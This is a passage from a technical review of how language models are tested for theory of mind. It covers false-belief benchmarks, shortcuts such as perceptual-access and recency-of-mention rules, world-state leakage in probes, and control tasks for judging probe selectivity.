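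The remaining errors don't all reflect a failure to draw the right conclusion from access, because the list that Yin and colleagues supplied leaves out unsuccessful searches. If an agent looks for a cup in the kitchen and finds it gone, the list still contains only the kitchen, and the model has to find the search in the story to conclude that the agent no longer knows where the cup is. The first two columns also aren't directly comparable, because listing every location an agent ever learned about, including those it has since rejected, can be harder than naming the one where it currently believes the object is. This may be why GPT-6.1 Sol did better on belief than on access.

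### Missing the event but knowing better

An agent who finds the cup missing from the kitchen has not seen anyone take it, but no longer believes it is there. The access rule fails in such cases because an agent can learn the result of an event without seeing it happen.

Ullman (2023) built several cases of this kind in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He was responding to Michal Kosinski, who had reported that language models could solve false-belief tasks at the level of nine-year-old children. One of Kosinski's stories is about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label and concludes that the bag contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 got both right.

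Ullman then changed details that should have changed the answer. In one version the bag is transparent, in another Sam cannot read, in a third a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label, and in a fourth she filled the bag herself. He made similar changes to the story about the cat. For each version, he measured the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to each possible completion of a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of".

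de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which generate a chain of thought before answering. Because Ullman's stories may have been in the models' training data, they wrote new ones on the same principles. They gave full marks only if both the answer and the explanation were correct. The last column of the table averages their scores for Claude with thinking switched on, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini over two questions per story.

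| What changes in the story | Correct belief | GPT-3.5's probability for the original answer | Reasoning models, mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 0.94 |
| Sam cannot read | not "chocolate" | 98% | 0.81 |
| A trusted friend told her | popcorn | 97% | 0.94 |
| She filled the bag herself | popcorn | 87% | 0.88 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | in the box | 94% | 0.13 |
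| The cat is on, not in, the containers | on the box | 97% | 0.00 |
| Mark phones John about the move | in the box | 97% | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 gave the original answer every time. The simple access rule would give the same answer in the last three rows, because John never sees the move. But another of Ullman's variations shows that GPT-3.5 was not simply following the access rule. In this version, John and Mark both leave and return, and the story states that they don't know what happened in the room while they were away. Mark moved the cat himself before he left, so the access rule correctly gives the box. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%. It may have relied on the absence marker, or on the general resemblance to a Sally-Anne story.

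GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to what the character could see. When Ullman asked about the transparent bag indirectly, with a sentence about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn. An earlier version of his paper had reported chocolate for this sentence too, a discrepancy he traced to a double space in the original prompt.

The reasoning models in the retest handled testimony and misleading labels well, so they did more than check whether the character saw the event. The two cases they failed are harder to interpret. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back "and enters the room". A human reader will probably assume that he sees the flower at once, but the story, unlike Ullman's version, doesn't mention that he looks around, and it adds that he doesn't know what happened. The expected answer,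 the suitcase, depends on an assumption about where he looks. A score of zero on this item is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the models failed to track beliefs.

Even so, one of the explanations contains a mistake. In summarizing its reasoning, Claude calls the story a "classic false belief task", notes that Adu doesn't know that Lin moved the flower, and concludes that he will look for it on the chest. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Adu can learn where the flower is without learning who moved it. De Haan and colleagues argue that the two difficult cases require a reader to picture the scene, which models can't easily do from text.

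Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story about the transparent container step by step to find out where models go wrong. They concluded in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that models often fail to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise reports that spelling out such implications resolves many of the errors. If this is right, a model may fail because it misjudges what the character could see, even if it can work out the character's belief once it knows that. A wrong answer in these stories would then be no stronger evidence against belief tracking than a right answer in a standard story is for it.

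A better rule would consider all of the character's evidence and answer with the state that her most recent reliable evidence supports, or with "doesn't know" if the evidence rules out her earlier belief without supporting a new one. Yin and colleagues use similar rules to determine the correct beliefs in their household stories. A message can create a belief, direct observation overrides a conflicting message, being in a room doesn't reveal what is in a closed container, and a belief persists when there is no new evidence. But a model that applied all these rules correctly would be doing much of what we mean by tracking beliefs, so the access rule looks less like a shortcut as more exceptions are added to it.

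### Confound or component?

Researchers who study children and animals have long disagreed about whether such rules count as understanding belief. Developmental psychologists often treat the insight that "seeing leads to knowing" as a step towards theory of mind, and Jung and colleagues chose their two tests with this sequence in mind. On this view, a probe that decodes whether the character saw the event is decoding a component of belief tracking.

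William Fabricius has argued that children can pass the false-belief task without considering what the character believes. According to his account of "perceptual access reasoning", many four- and five-year-olds reason that a person who doesn't see something doesn't know about it, and that a person who doesn't know will get it wrong. They conclude that Sally will look in the wrong place. The only options are a basket and a box, and the wrong one is the basket, so they give the right answer.

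The access rule selects the old state, whereas perceptual access reasoning selects any state that is wrong. The two give the same answer when a test offers only two options or a probe is trained on only two statements per story. If Noor misses the swap, the statement that is true for her is also the one that is false in the world. A third statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains soy milk," would distinguish the two rules, because it is false in the world but Noor doesn't believe it.

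True-belief stories can also distinguish perceptual access reasoning from belief reasoning. Suppose a character knows that an object is in a cupboard, leaves the room, and returns without the object having been moved. Children who use perceptual access reasoning should expect him to get its location wrong, because he was away and cannot see into the cupboard. In 2010, Fabricius and colleagues reported that many children who passed false-belief tasks failed true-belief ones. Hannes Rakoczy and Nese Oktay-Gür dispute the interpretation. They suggest that older children fail because they find it odd for an adult to ask where somebody will look when the answer is obvious, and so suspect a trick.

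Some language models show a similar pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results in which OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 100% of the false-belief questions in a paraphrased version of ToMi but only 36% of the true-belief ones. For the smaller o3-mini, more reasoning effort raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5% and lowered it on true-belief questions from 65.5% to 28.5%. These models may treat any character in such a story as mistaken, but the scores alone are not enough to establish the cause.

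*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests for this kind of mistake more directly. In its text-based game, a model can give up half a point to tell a teammate what is in a container. In some rounds, the teammate leaves and the contents change. In others, the contents stay the same, or somebody moves them and then moves them back, so the teammate missed something but her belief is still true. A model that assumes an absent teammate must be wrong will lose points by telling her what she already believes. Without a chain of thought, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched a small group of human players.

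Ackerman also made the rounds harder in two ways. For models that answered without a chain of thought, adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect, but adding events that changed what somebody knew or believed reduced accuracy. He takes this as suggestive evidence that the models track what people know and believe. The result counts against the simplest shortcut, but a model could also succeed by comparing the last contents the teammate saw with the final contents, and extra changes would presumably make this comparison harder too.

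The debate about animals began with a similar problem. In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food and preferred the piece that the dominant could not see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that the subordinate might have learned a rule about behaviour, such as "a dominant goes for food it has faced". They argued that such experiments can't distinguish reasoning about minds from reasoning about behaviour alone, because any animal has to infer what others see from how they look and act. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman made a similar objection in 2005 to a study in which 15-month-old infants seemed to expect an adult to act on a false belief. The infants might simply know that people look for things where they last saw them, which is the access rule for a misplaced object.

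Povinelli and Vonk accepted that a different experiment, based on a proposal by Cecilia Heyes, could settle the matter. An animal first wears two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that differ on the outside only in colour. It then encounters people wearing them. It has never observed how anyone behaves in either pair, so it has no rule about behaviour to rely on. If it treats the person in the opaque goggles as unable to see, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing.

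In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues ran a version with 18-month-old infants. Some infants had worn an opaque blindfold, and others a trick blindfold that they could see through. All of them then watched a puppet take away an object while an adult wore a blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards where the adult would wrongly expect the object to be. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues obtained a similar result with great apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. The infant evidence is less secure than it once seemed, because several related experiments that measure where infants look in anticipation have failed to replicate.

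These experiments answer the objection that the subjects rely on a familiar outward cue. They don't show that the subjects represent beliefs, because the access rule still predicts every result. The adult either could or could not see the object disappear, and the rule predicts that she will look where she last saw it. In the terms used for language models, the goggles separate access from absence markers but not from belief. Robert Lurz has argued that the experiments may not even show that the subjects understand seeing, since a subject could learn merely that one barrier leaves a clear line of gaze to an object and the other does not.

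A text-only counterpart could introduce a made-up material, "velt", early in the story as either transparent or opaque, then have Noor stand behind a velt screen during the swap. The sentence about Noor would be identical in both versions, so a probe could distinguish them only by using the definition of velt, not by relying on "does not see". To rule out that the probe had merely detected the word "opaque", a researcher could train it on ordinary stories and test it on these.

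Other researchers look for a single internal variable that connects many different cues with many different actions. Andrew Whiten suggested in the 1990s that attributing a mental state becomes the simpler explanation when there is such a variable, because a separate rule for every combination soon becomes unwieldy. In a language model, the same probe direction would have to respond to a closed door, a phone call and an unreadable label according to what each implies about the character's belief. The model would also have to use that direction both to predict what she will do and to report what she thinks. Experiments that swap information about visibility between stories, described in a later section, begin to test whether models use such a variable.

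Ullman is more sceptical about what breadth can prove. With enough examples of each variation in its training data, a model might cover the space of possible stories without learning the principle behind them. He therefore holds that what matters is how a system arrives at its answers, and that passing the tests may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a child. Probes can help show how a model arrives at its answers only if the stories vary belief while keeping access fixed. For example, Noor could be out of the room during the swap in two stories, with a coworker phoning her about it in only one. In both stories *a* is 0, but her belief differs. A probe that detects only whether she saw the swap will give the same output for both.

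## The true state of the world and the last-mentioned state

A model that reports what is in the pitcher, regardless of what Noor saw, will still be right about her belief whenever that belief is true. World-state leakage occurs when a probe or an answer scores well on a character's belief by reading what is true in the story. How much leakage can add to a score depends on the mix of stories in the test.

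### How the mix of stories sets the baseline

The protagonist label matches the oracle label on items from true-belief stories and is its opposite on items from false-belief stories. A probe that reads the world state perfectly therefore gets every true-belief item right and every false-belief item wrong, so its accuracy on the protagonist label is *q*, the share of test items that come from true-belief stories. If that share is 80%, the probe scores 80% without tracking anyone's belief.

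If the probe reads the world state correctly with probability *r* in both kinds of story, its expected accuracy is

$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-r)$$

The best heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct predicted the oracle label about 97% of the time. With *r* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.8, the formula gives 78%, so an imperfect reading lowers the score very little. A trained probe can also reverse its answer, so a test with only 20% true-belief items is just as easy. The baseline is therefore the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, not 50%.

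Stories in which nothing changes count towards *q*, because the character's belief is true in them. If a researcher uses equal numbers of stories in which Noor sees the swap, stories in which she misses it, and musician stories, *q* is two thirds and the baseline rises from 50% to 67%. The musician stories are useful, but not if the researcher averages the results over all three kinds of story.

The same calculation applies to a model's answers. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 95% of true-belief questions and 33% of false-belief questions correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 64% on a balanced test and 83% on a test with 80% true-belief items. Scoring the two conditions separately reveals the problem, since a model that always reports the true state of the world would get 100% of true-belief questions right and 0% of false-belief questions.

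The BigToM stories used for probing are balanced, so this simple kind of leakage can't explain the scores of Mistral's layer-10 heads. It is a greater risk with an unbalanced training set, because the oracle label is much easier to decode than the protagonist label and a probe will learn whichever predicts its training labels better.

### Last in the text

Stories usually report events in the order they happen, so the state that is true at the end is usually the one the text mentions last. Noor's story mentions oat milk first and almond milk last. A model could therefore pick out "almond milk" by its position, without working out what the coworker did.

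Rewording the event separates the true state from the last-mentioned state. The coworker's action can be written as "she swaps the oat milk for almond milk" or "she puts almond milk in the pitcher in place of the oat milk." Both describe the same event, but the second mentions the oat milk last, although the pitcher now holds almond milk.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Milk named last | Milk in the pitcher | Noor's belief |
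|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond | almond | almond |
| yes | oat | almond | almond |
| no | almond | almond | oat |
| no | oat | almond | oat |

A probe that reads the true state of the world and a probe that reads the last-mentioned state each get two of the four beliefs right, but not the same two. Standard stories include only the cases in the first and third rows, where both probes give the same answers.

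The two readings need separate tests because they support different conclusions. A model that reports the true state has at least understood the event, and its mistake is ignoring Noor's point of view, whereas one that reports the last-mentioned state may not have understood anything. The difference also affects claims about the oracle label, which Zhu and colleagues treat as the model's own belief about the story. If a probe for that label detects recency of mention, it is no evidence that the model has such a belief.

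A combined term also does not show that the model follows the access rule. In standard stories, the model could instead select the last-mentioned milk if Noor saw the swap and the first-mentioned milk if she didn't. A protagonist probe can exceed the 75% ceiling for an additive code by reading the result of either procedure.

### What a 70-million-parameter model could be reading

Bortoletto and colleagues found that a probe could predict the oracle label with about 95% accuracy from Pythia-70M, the smallest model they studied. For the protagonist label, probes reached only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which is about 170 times as large, and about 80% on Llama-2-13B. In general, the oracle label was decodable from the first layers, but the protagonist label became decodable only in the intermediate ones.

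Part of the gap between oracle and protagonist accuracy comes from the labels, because the oracle label depends on one variable and the protagonist label depends on a combination of two. A probe could reach Pythia-12B's 60% by adding the separate contributions of the two variables. Llama-2-13B's 80% is higher than that method allows, so the model probably also represents the combination.

It would still be surprising if such a small model tracked the events in nearly every story. At least three simpler cues could be enough to produce the oracle label.

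Recency of mention is the obvious candidate for a confound. While the model processes the last word of "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", an attention head can attend to earlier occurrences of the same words and pass on their positions.

A probe could also identify the true statement from how often the story mentions each milk. Noor's story mentions oat milk three times: when the customer orders it, when she fills the pitcher, and when the coworker swaps it. It mentions almond milk only once. If other stories follow this pattern, the true statement is the one that names the item mentioned less often.

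Finally, a probe might be able to predict the label from the statement alone, without using the story. If the events in a dataset tend to be mishaps, statements about the new state will contain words like "spoiled" or "broken" more often than statements about the old one. A probe could learn that such words go with the label "true", and this shortcut would also work on held-out stories from the same dataset.

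These possibilities lead to different predictions. A probe on the activations for the statement alone would measure what its wording alone reveals. The musician story would test for frequency. Oat milk is the true answer and almond milk is never mentioned, so a probe that had learned to prefer the rarer wording would choose almond milk. A probe that had learned to choose the last-mentioned state would still be correct, so detecting such a probe requires the reversed wording from the table.

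Bortoletto and colleagues included a prompt specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story, since a statement can be false at the start and true at the end. This removes the ambiguity but not the confound, because the final state is also the one mentioned last. Their control with randomly permuted labels can't detect the confound, because permuting the labels breaks their connection with recency as well as with the facts.

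### When the event never happens

Another way to isolate the world state is to change it. In most false-belief datasets the object always moves, so researchers can't tell a model that registers the move from one that assumes it. In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) added "counter-scenarios" in which the crucial event doesn't happen. They tested four open vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

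The Relay Chain dataset consists of short sequences of pictures of a grid. Two agents each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, and a third agent, the traveller, has to pass through both gates. Agents can see up to five squares away. The lever is close enough to the gate for its holder to see the traveller cross in the true-belief layout, but too far away in the false-belief layout. Each of the 444 scenarios appears in both layouts. The event happens in 300 scenarios but not in the other 144, for example because the traveller stops three squares before the gate.

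Majumdar and colleagues assign each item's "belief" label according to whether the agent saw the event, so the label records perceptual access to an event that took place. A lever holder who can't see the gate need not have a false belief, since she may not know whether the traveller has crossed.

The correct answer to "Does the lever holder see the traveller cross?" is yes if the traveller crosses in view and no in the other three cases. The first five rows of the table give the expected accuracy of different ways of answering, and the last four give the results for one of the two lever holders.

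| Basis of the answer, or model | Crosses, gate in view | Crosses, gate out of view | Never crosses, gate in view | Never crosses, gate out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the traveller crosses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the gate is in view | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
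| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 0% | 57% | 52% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 84% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Without the counter-scenarios, the results would have only the first two columns. A model that always answers "yes" would then look the same as one that reads the world state, and a model that checks only whether the gate is in view would look perfect. Averaging over the whole dataset also hides differences, since always answering "no" and reading the world state both score 66%.

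Qwen2-VL and Gemma match the pattern for a world-state reader exactly, and InternVL comes close. These models answer a question about what the agent sees by reporting what happened. Majumdar and colleagues say that every model shows this pattern, but LLaVA doesn't. It answered "yes" in about half the cases where nobody crossed. For the other lever holder, it answered "yes" in 90% of these cases when the gate was in view and 58% when it was out of view, which is closer to always answering "yes" than to reporting what happened.

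The models' answers partly reflected what the agent could see. When the traveller crossed, Qwen2-VL and Gemma were almost perfect in both layouts at judging whether this lever holder knew that the traveller had crossed. When the traveller never crossed but the gate was in view, they were right only about half the time, and InternVL was never right. The lever holder knew what had happened because she could see that nobody had crossed, but InternVL said she knew only when there was a crossing to see.

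Majumdar and colleagues paired each scenario with a true statement, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", and its negation, and tested whether probes could tell which was true. The probes reached 81.5% accuracy on Qwen2-VL, 94.5% on Gemma, 78.1% on LLaVA and 93.3% on InternVL, against a stated chance level of 50%.

That chance level is too low if the pairs cover all four kinds of scenario as described. The negated statement is true in three of the four kinds, so a probe that detects only the negation would score 66%. By the reasoning behind the 75% ceiling, a probe with separate directions for the event, the view and the negation could reach about 83%. It would classify the negated statement as true in those three kinds, and both statements as true when the traveller crosses in view. The scores for Gemma and InternVL therefore suggest that these models combine the variables,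 but the scores for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA don't show that those models do.

Some of the training examples differed in whether the picture was masked to show only what the agent could see, the feature that made the GridToM probes hard to interpret. Majumdar and colleagues strengthened their result by repeating the test with the full view and the original captions throughout, which changed the best probe's accuracy by at most two points.

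Majumdar and colleagues then pushed the activations of 56 attention heads along the "belief" direction and in the opposite direction. For the lever holder in the table, 15% to 41% of the answers about what she sees differed between the two directions, depending on the model, but at most 6% of the answers about whether she should release the lever did. They conclude that the models represent the agent's belief but don't use it to choose actions. But without steering, every model recommended holding the lever in every scenario, for both lever holders, and a preference that strong may be hard to shift by steering along any direction. The direction was also trained on what the agent saw, so its effect on the answers is evidence about access rather than belief.

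### Eight benchmarks and their shortcuts

Counter-scenarios test for shortcuts that the researcher has already thought of. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched for unknown ones. They had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of stories about nested beliefs, and it did better on the most complicated questions than on the simple ones. This led them to audit eight theory-of-mind datasets with two tests.

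In the first test, a language model reads a small sample of questions with their answers and proposes rules that might predict the answers, such as "choose the last-mentioned container". The researchers turn each rule *h* into a short program and measure its accuracy on a separate set of *n* questions:

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\{h(x) = y\}$$

Here *x* is the story with its question, *y* is the correct answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the rule gets it right. The baseline *A*₀ is the accuracy of guessing among *K* options or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A rule counts as a shortcut if

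$$A(h) - A_0 \ge 0.2$$

and the difference is statistically significant.

The second test looks for superficial features of the answer options, such as their length or how many words they share with the story. For each feature *Z*, it measures the mutual information with the correctness label *Y*, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y)$$

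Here *H*(*Y*), the entropy of *Y*, is the uncertainty about the label without the feature, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the feature. Dividing by *H*(*Y*) puts the result on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the feature determines the label). Zhong and colleagues average the scaled values over the features and flag a dataset if the average reaches 0.15 or if the dataset fails the other test.

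Of the eight datasets, ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed, while OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed. Very different kinds of rules beat the four that failed.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost agent leaves | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
| ExploreToM | For questions about rooms, name the only or most prominent room | 98% on the 58% of questions it covers |
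| ExploreToM | For questions about containers, name the last one mentioned | 72% on the other 42% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% of those questions |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", name the first container | 98% of those questions |
| FANToM | For "Does this person know ...?", answer "yes" if the name appears in the short context | 85% of those questions |
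| FANToM | Reject the option that contains "does not provide" | 100% of two-choice factual questions |

ExploreToM provides the clearest example of recency of mention. Its two rules together get 87% of the questions right, and adding a third rule for questions about the beginning of the story raises this to 91%, even though none of the three depends on what a character believes.

ToMi is a weaker case than it appears. Questions with "really", "now" or "beginning" ask where the object is or was, not where somebody thinks it is. The rules answer these questions correctly because the last container is where the object is. Zhong and colleagues report that the two rules reach 75% in aggregate, but give no accuracy for belief questions. The result does show that a single score for the whole benchmark would be misleading, since much of it can come from questions about the facts.

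The Hi-ToM rule doesn't use the world state. A fourth-order question asks where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is, and the rule gives the object's location when A left, regardless of B, C and D. For a question about A alone, this is the access rule from the previous section. Hi-ToM therefore fails to test nested beliefs, because the simplest rule for a single belief correctly answers nearly all of its nested questions. The FANToM rule about names may also be related to access, since a person whose name appears in part of a conversation was probably there to hear it.

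The tests measure how well a rule predicts the answers, not whether the rule is a shortcut. The audit didn't include BigToM's forward-belief questions, but the access rule would score 100% on them, so the dataset would fail. Someone who considers the access rule part of belief tracking would disagree with that result. A pass isn't conclusive either, because the method may miss some shortcuts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't count rules that beat the baseline by less than 20 points.

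To find out whether models learn such rules, they trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ExploreToM. With each of three training methods, the models scored 93% to 96% on new questions from the same dataset. But on Hi-ToM, the smaller model's score fell from 38.5% to between 31% and 33%, and the larger one's from 43.6% to between 34% and 35%. Training on ExploreToM made the models worse at tracking where the object was when somebody left. This fits the hypothesis that they learned to name the last container, although the accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which rule they used. A probe trained and tested on a single dataset could have the same weakness.

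### Passages that balance the order of mention

For a 2023 study of GPT-3, Sean Trott and other researchers wrote a set of passages whose design rules out recency of mention as an explanation. In one, Ed comes home and puts his keys in the hall and his bag in the study. Seana later moves the keys to the study. The passage ends with an incomplete sentence about Ed, and the model has to supply the location.

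There are 12 such scenarios, and each has 16 versions, which combine four choices:

- Ed either sees Seana move the keys or doesn't.
- The last sentence is about what he thinks or about what he does, such as looking for the keys.
- The opening mentions either the hall or the study first.
- Seana moves the keys either "from the hall to the study" or "to the study from the hall".

The result is 192 passages, each of which mentions both locations exactly twice. A model that always names the first-mentioned location, the last-mentioned location or the true location gets half of them right. A model can do better only if its answers depend on whether Ed saw the move. However, the passages don't separate belief from access or from absence markers, because Ed "watches" in one version and "doesn't see" in the other.

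Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used the passages to test 41 open models from five families. For each passage, they computed the log odds of the old location against the new one:

$$\log p(\text{old location}) - \log p(\text{new location})$$

A positive value means the model favours the old location. A regression was then fitted to each model's values, with all four choices as predictors. Removing the predictor for what the character saw made the fit worse for 14 of the 41 models, and in each case the effect was in the right direction.

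The best model, a version of OLMo 2 13B, got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for human readers. The average over all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that a model would get by always choosing the last-mentioned state. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Seven additional models, including Llama 3 70B, were all sensitive to what the character saw, but none scored higher than 73.4%. The sample doesn't include the strongest closed models.

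Because the order of mention is balanced, it can't account for the differences between true-belief and false-belief passages, though it may still have influenced individual answers. Trott and colleagues include it in their regressions only as a control and don't report the size of its effect, so we don't know how many of the models' errors came from recency.

### "Thinks" and "looks"

Trott and colleagues found that the wording of the last sentence strongly affected the models' answers. Models were more likely to complete the sentence with the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Human readers showed the same tendency, and the size of their effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

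One possible explanation is how people use the verb "thinks". Somebody who says "John thinks the book is in the box" often means to suggest that it isn't there, since "John knows" would be more natural if it were. A model could learn this association from text and become less likely to give the true location when the verb is "thinks". Trott and colleagues note that the model would still have to work out what is true.

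Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, examined the effect in 17 open models on the same 192 passages. They found that "thinks" improved accuracy on false-belief passages but reduced it on true-belief ones. They also searched OLMo 2's training data and found no copies of the passages, so the models hadn't memorised the answers.

The accuracies for OLMo 2 models before instruction training are easiest to interpret as the percentage of answers that name the old location, which is correct only when the character did not see the move.

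| OLMo 2 | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

After "goes to get", the 7B model named the new location almost every time, whether or not the character knew about the move. Half of the passages mention the old location last, so the model can't have been naming whichever location was mentioned last. It behaved as if it were using the object's actual location, or at least the words "to the study", which mark where the object ends up.

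The 13B model's false-belief score is misleading. After "thinks", the model was right in 94% of false-belief passages, but it also named the old location in 81% of the passages in which the character had watched the move. Whether the character saw the move changed how often the model named the old location by only 13 points, compared with 44 points after "goes to get", so most of its apparent success came from the verb. A model that picks the old location whenever it reads "thinks" makes the same prediction as the perceptual access reasoning that Fabricius attributes to young children, but its answer doesn't depend on whether the character was there.

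Across the 17 models, larger ones did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief passages. Instruction training weakened this pattern, and training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it.

The statements in the BigToM probing experiments avoid this confound because they describe the milk, not what Noor thinks. A dataset that used "Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk" would introduce the confound, and a probe might then respond to the verb as well as the story.

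Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found the effect in the activations. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, they calculated the average difference in activations between passages ending with "thinks" and those ending with "goes to get", excluding the scenario being tested. Adding this "think vector" to a middle layer made the model more accurate on false-belief passages without "thinks" and less accurate on the corresponding true-belief passages. Subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" improved accuracy. An intervention can therefore correct a model's false-belief answers merely by making it favour the old location. To count as evidence of better belief tracking, an intervention would have to raise accuracy on false-belief passages without lowering it on true-belief ones.

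## Control tasks and probe selectivity

A probe's score may reflect the probe's capacity to learn rather than what the language model has computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Bortoletto and colleagues adapted this method to false-belief stories and made it central to their argument that their probes detect beliefs.

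### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as noun or adjective. A probe might succeed because the model represents the word's grammatical role in its sentence. But many words almost always belong to the same category, so the probe could also identify the word and output the label it had in training.

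The control task measures how well a probe can memorise. It assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech categories at random. If "cup" is assigned "adjective", every "cup" in the data has that label, whatever the sentence. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Memorising also helps on held-out sentences, because most of their words occur in the training sentences.

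Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
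| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes looked equally good on the real task. But those with large hidden layers also learned about 93% of the random labels, and even the linear probe learned 71%. The larger probes' success with real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang also found that, in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had labeled it as singular. They suspect that the probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately, then combined them itself. A probe with a hidden layer could combine *a* and *s* in the same way.

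A control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4 because the identity of each word was harder to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) proposes a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By selectivity it would be the worst of the probes in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested that it was the best. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. That assumption fails because, if every "cup" has the same random label, anything that identifies the word also predicts the label.

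### Permuted belief labels

Bortoletto and colleagues trained and tested control probes on randomly permuted protagonist labels. These probes scored at chance in every model. The Llama-2 probes were selective because they did much better on the real labels, but most Pythia probes were too inaccurate on those labels to be selective. From this control and a second one, described below, they concluded that "probes capture structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations".

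How much the control can show depends on how they permuted the labels and split the data. They describe the labels only as "randomly permuted", which most naturally means that they shuffled them across individual texts. In that case, the label of a held-out text has nothing to do with its activation or with anything in the training set. With two equally frequent labels, any probe will then have an expected accuracy of

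$$P(\hat{y} = y) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When labels are random, a linear probe, a huge neural network and a lookup table that stores every training example all score at chance on held-out examples. The chance scores that Bortoletto and colleagues report therefore don't support their conclusion that high-dimensional probes can't learn random labels. Their largest probes have enough weights to fit every training label and could still score 50% on the held-out ones.

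Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning random labels to words, which recur, rather than to single occurrences. In BigToM, stories recur. For each of the 200 templates, a researcher could choose at random whether the statement naming the new state or the one naming the old state counts as true, regardless of what the character saw. If texts from the same story appeared in both the training and held-out sets, a probe that memorised the statements would do well on this control.

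The published experiments show signs of having split stories in this way. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores in the earliest layers to overfitting. When they stopped training the probes on Llama-2-7B-chat after fewer than ten iterations, the scores returned to chance. But overfitting alone lowers accuracy only to chance, and the control probes, which must have overfitted too, stayed at 50%.

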